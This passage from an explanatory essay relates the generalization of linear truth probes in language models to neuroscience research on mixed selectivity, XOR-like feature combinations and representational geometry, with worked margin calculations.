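The margin formula suggests why. The shares of variance that Poulis and colleagues measured along the general truth direction and the reversing one are proportional to α² and β². If the directions are perpendicular, a probe trained only on affirmative statements at layer 7 has a margin factor of (10 − 38)/(10 + 38), or −0.58, on negated statements, so it should get most of them wrong. At layer 12, where the shares were equal, the factor is zero. In the middle layers, where the general direction dominates, the probe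 should transfer to negated statements.

A model can represent some combinations of features as strongly as basic features, such as the XOR of whether a statement contains "not" and whether it is true. These combinations are more likely to harm a probe's generalization than weakly represented ones with no evident use.

### Telling inputs apart and treating them alike

Neuroscientists had encountered a similar problem in networks of neurons that mix their inputs at random. In *The sparseness of mixed selectivity neurons controls the generalization–discrimination trade-off*, Barak, Rigotti and Fusi (2013) asked how often such neurons should respond. A readout has to discriminate between similar inputs that require different responses, such as the same object in two contexts. It also has to generalize, which here means responding the same way to noisy versions of one input.

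A small calculation shows the conflict. Let each neuron respond when a random weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. The inputs come from two sources of equal size, such as object and context, and each element is +1 or −1. Two inputs that share only the object have a correlation of 0.5. An input and a noisy copy with 5% of its elements reversed have a correlation of 0.9. The layer changes both correlations:

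| Share of inputs to which a neuron responds | Correlation for same object, different context | Correlation for noisy copies |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| 10% | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 1% | 0.12 | 0.54 |

Discrimination is easier when the first correlation is low, and generalization is easier when the second is high. Making neurons respond more rarely lowers both. Barak and colleagues found that the response frequency that best balances discrimination and generalization depends on the task, but was close to 10% in all the realistic situations they analyzed.

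That figure applies to tasks that involve distinguishing separate patterns. *Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning* extends the theory to smooth relationships between inputs and outputs, such as those needed to control movement, and finds that much denser activity is best for them. In these tasks, nearby inputs need nearly the same output, so a layer that represents them very differently loses useful information about their similarity.

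### Both properties in the same neurons

Marks's probes had to transfer to a new combination of features, which is more demanding than tolerating noise. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* illustrates this kind of transfer with colored shapes. A linear readout learns to tell circles from triangles using only red shapes and is then tested on blue ones. Its accuracy on the blue shapes is called the cross-condition generalization performance.

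Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, measured this in monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw one of four familiar images and had to release a button or keep holding it. A correct response earned a reward for two of the images and only avoided a time-out for the other two. Every 50 to 70 trials, the rules for all four images changed without warning. After seeing that the rule for one image had changed, the monkeys did better than chance on images they had not yet seen under the new rules. They had evidently learned that the rules change together, so their brains had to represent the current set of rules, or context, although nothing on the screen showed it.

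Bernardi and colleagues used a task with four images in two contexts, making eight conditions that can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways. Three of the splits correspond to the context, the reward and the correct action. They trained a linear readout for each split and averaged the accuracies, a measure they call shattering dimensionality. They also measured how well readouts transferred to conditions left out of training. In the hippocampus and two regions of the prefrontal cortex, readouts for several variables transferred well, and a linear readout could still recover many of the other splits. The same was true of simulated multilayer networks.

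A high average accuracy is weaker evidence of readable combinations than it seems. If the neurons represented only context, reward and action, along three perpendicular directions, the eight conditions would form a cube. A plane could separate the two groups perfectly in only 7 of the 35 splits, but it could classify seven of the eight conditions correctly in another 24 and six in the remaining 4. Without noise, the average accuracy would therefore be 89%. The accuracies for the splits that correspond to XORs are more informative individually than as part of the average.

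Bernardi and colleagues explain how a representation can make combinations readable and still generalize. They start with a flat square whose corners are the four combinations of two variables, where a linear readout of either variable transfers perfectly. Moving the corners out of the plane makes XOR readable too, and in their simulations the readouts of both variables still transferred well over a wide range of distortions.

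Bernardi and colleagues also use a parallelism score, which compares the direction that separates circles from triangles among red shapes with the direction that does so among blue ones. For a and b, the two directions are (α, β) and (α, −β), and the cosine of the angle between them is (α² − β²)/(α² + β²). The parallelism score therefore equals the factor by which Marks's margin shrinks. Marks assumes a score of zero, but a moderately distorted square has a score well above that.

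### How training chooses between them

The size of a network's initial weights affects how many combinations it keeps. In *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022) trained networks with one layer of ReLU neurons on images of a blob. The answer depended on the blob's horizontal position in one context and its vertical position in the other, so the task requires interactions between the context and each position.

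Networks initialized with a weight scale of 3.0 barely changed their input weights. They learned mainly by adjusting the readout of a nearly random layer, up to ten times faster than networks initialized at 0.01. The networks with small initial weights learned a more selective solution, in which up to about 60% of neurons responded in only one context and mostly represented the position that mattered there. Removing these neurons cut accuracy to about 70%, while removing the neurons that responded in both contexts did not reduce accuracy.

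| | Initial scale 3.0 | Initial scale 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Principal components that explain 95% of the variance | 9 | 6 |
| Components needed for full accuracy | 8 | 3 |
| Learning speed | Up to ten times faster | Slower |
| Tolerance of noise in the input | Lower | Higher |

The selective networks thus computed the interactions that the task required and suppressed position information that didn't matter in the current context. This fits the scarcity view, although the networks had no obvious shortage of neurons. Networks that started with large weights reached a similar solution when Flesch and colleagues penalized the squares of their weights.

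People learned a similar task with pictures of trees instead of blobs, and scans of their prefrontal and parietal regions matched the selective networks. People whose scans matched more closely also kept the two rules apart better, though the correlations were modest (0.27 to 0.38). Greater tolerance of noise doesn't guarantee transfer to new conditions, and Flesch and colleagues leave open how the two kinds of solution relate to generalization.

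The activation function matters too. In *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*, Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024) trained networks with one hidden layer on noisy inputs from four random clusters, two labelled 0 and two labelled 1. The clusters can be divided into pairs in two other ways, neither of which helps with the task. If the label is a, one of these splits can serve as b, and the other is then a ⊕ b.

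At the start, a linear readout could recover both of the splits the network wasn't trained on, and do it well, because four random points don't lie in one plane. During training, these splits became more readable in ReLU networks and less readable in networks with tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at both ends. In the tanh networks, the readout for the trained label generalized better to clusters left out of its training.

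Alleman and colleagues attribute the difference to how each function levels off. A ReLU neuron learns only from inputs that activate it, so if it happens to respond more strongly to the first cluster than to the second, training widens the gap. A tanh neuron learns least from inputs to which it already responds strongly, which evens out its responses to clusters with the same label. To test this explanation, they capped ReLU at 1 so that it leveled off at both ends. The capped networks behaved almost exactly like those with tanh.

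The same difference appeared in networks with five or ten hidden layers and in image classifiers, including ResNet-18, though its size varied. Many language models use activation functions that, like ReLU, level off on only one side. If the result carries over to them, training may strengthen combinations already present in their early layers even when nothing uses those combinations. But the network in the experiment preserved a combination that was already readable in the input, the clusters' XOR, so the experiment doesn't show that networks create new ones.

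When the clusters form a flat square and the label is an XOR, one layer has to create the combination. In this case, neither tanh nor ReLU networks transferred the label well. Between these extremes, tanh networks discarded most of the input's structure as soon as the label was slightly readable from the input, while ReLU networks changed gradually. Noise during training made tanh networks behave more like ReLU networks, with a sharp transition.

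In the brain, the balance between readable combinations and generalization may shift as an animal learns. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* explores this with two models of how neurons could respond to color, shape and their XOR. In the first, neurons mix all three at random, which makes many combinations readable but transfers poorly. Neurons in the second represent little beyond what the task requires, so fewer combinations are readable but the representation transfers well.

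*Cerebellar output shapes cortical preparatory activity during motor adaptation* reports that when stimulation interfered with signals from the cerebellum, cortical activity became higher-dimensional while animals prepared to move, and readouts transferred less well between conditions. The stimulation may have caused these two changes separately, so the extra dimensions may not be the reason for the poorer transfer. The increase in dimensionality also does not show which combinations became readable.

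### How strong a combination should be

A representation can support both transfer and arbitrary functions of two features if it gives single features strong directions and their interactions weaker ones. How much weaker depends on the noise and on how many features may change. With one changing feature and noise of equal size σ in every direction, a probe for a that learned while b was constant has a margin of (α² − β²)/√(α² + β²) when b changes. A readout of the XOR has a margin of β. The two are equal when

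β = α/√3,

or about 0.58α, whatever the noise. If σ is a quarter of α, both readouts are then about 99% accurate. Raising β to 0.75α makes the XOR readout 99.9% accurate but cuts the transferred probe to 92%.

When ten features may all change at once, the balance moves to about 0.26α, and both readouts are right only about 85% of the time at the same noise level. Even without training, a random layer makes pairs weaker than single features, about a quarter as strong with ten equally strong features and a fortieth as strong with 1,000. This protects a probe for a single feature but leaves the pairs more vulnerable to noise. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* reports that when noise was added to the inputs of a simulated network, the neurons with the most complex selectivity lost it fastest, and the network's performance fell along with its mixed selectivity.

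A network that relies on a particular XOR therefore has to represent it more strongly than the others. This can leave most probes largely unaffected, because a strong a ⊕ b misleads a probe for a only if b was nearly constant in the probe's training data and then changes. For a researcher who wants a probe for truth, the features most worth varying are those whose combinations with truth the model is likely to use, so "not" deserves more care than "Alice".
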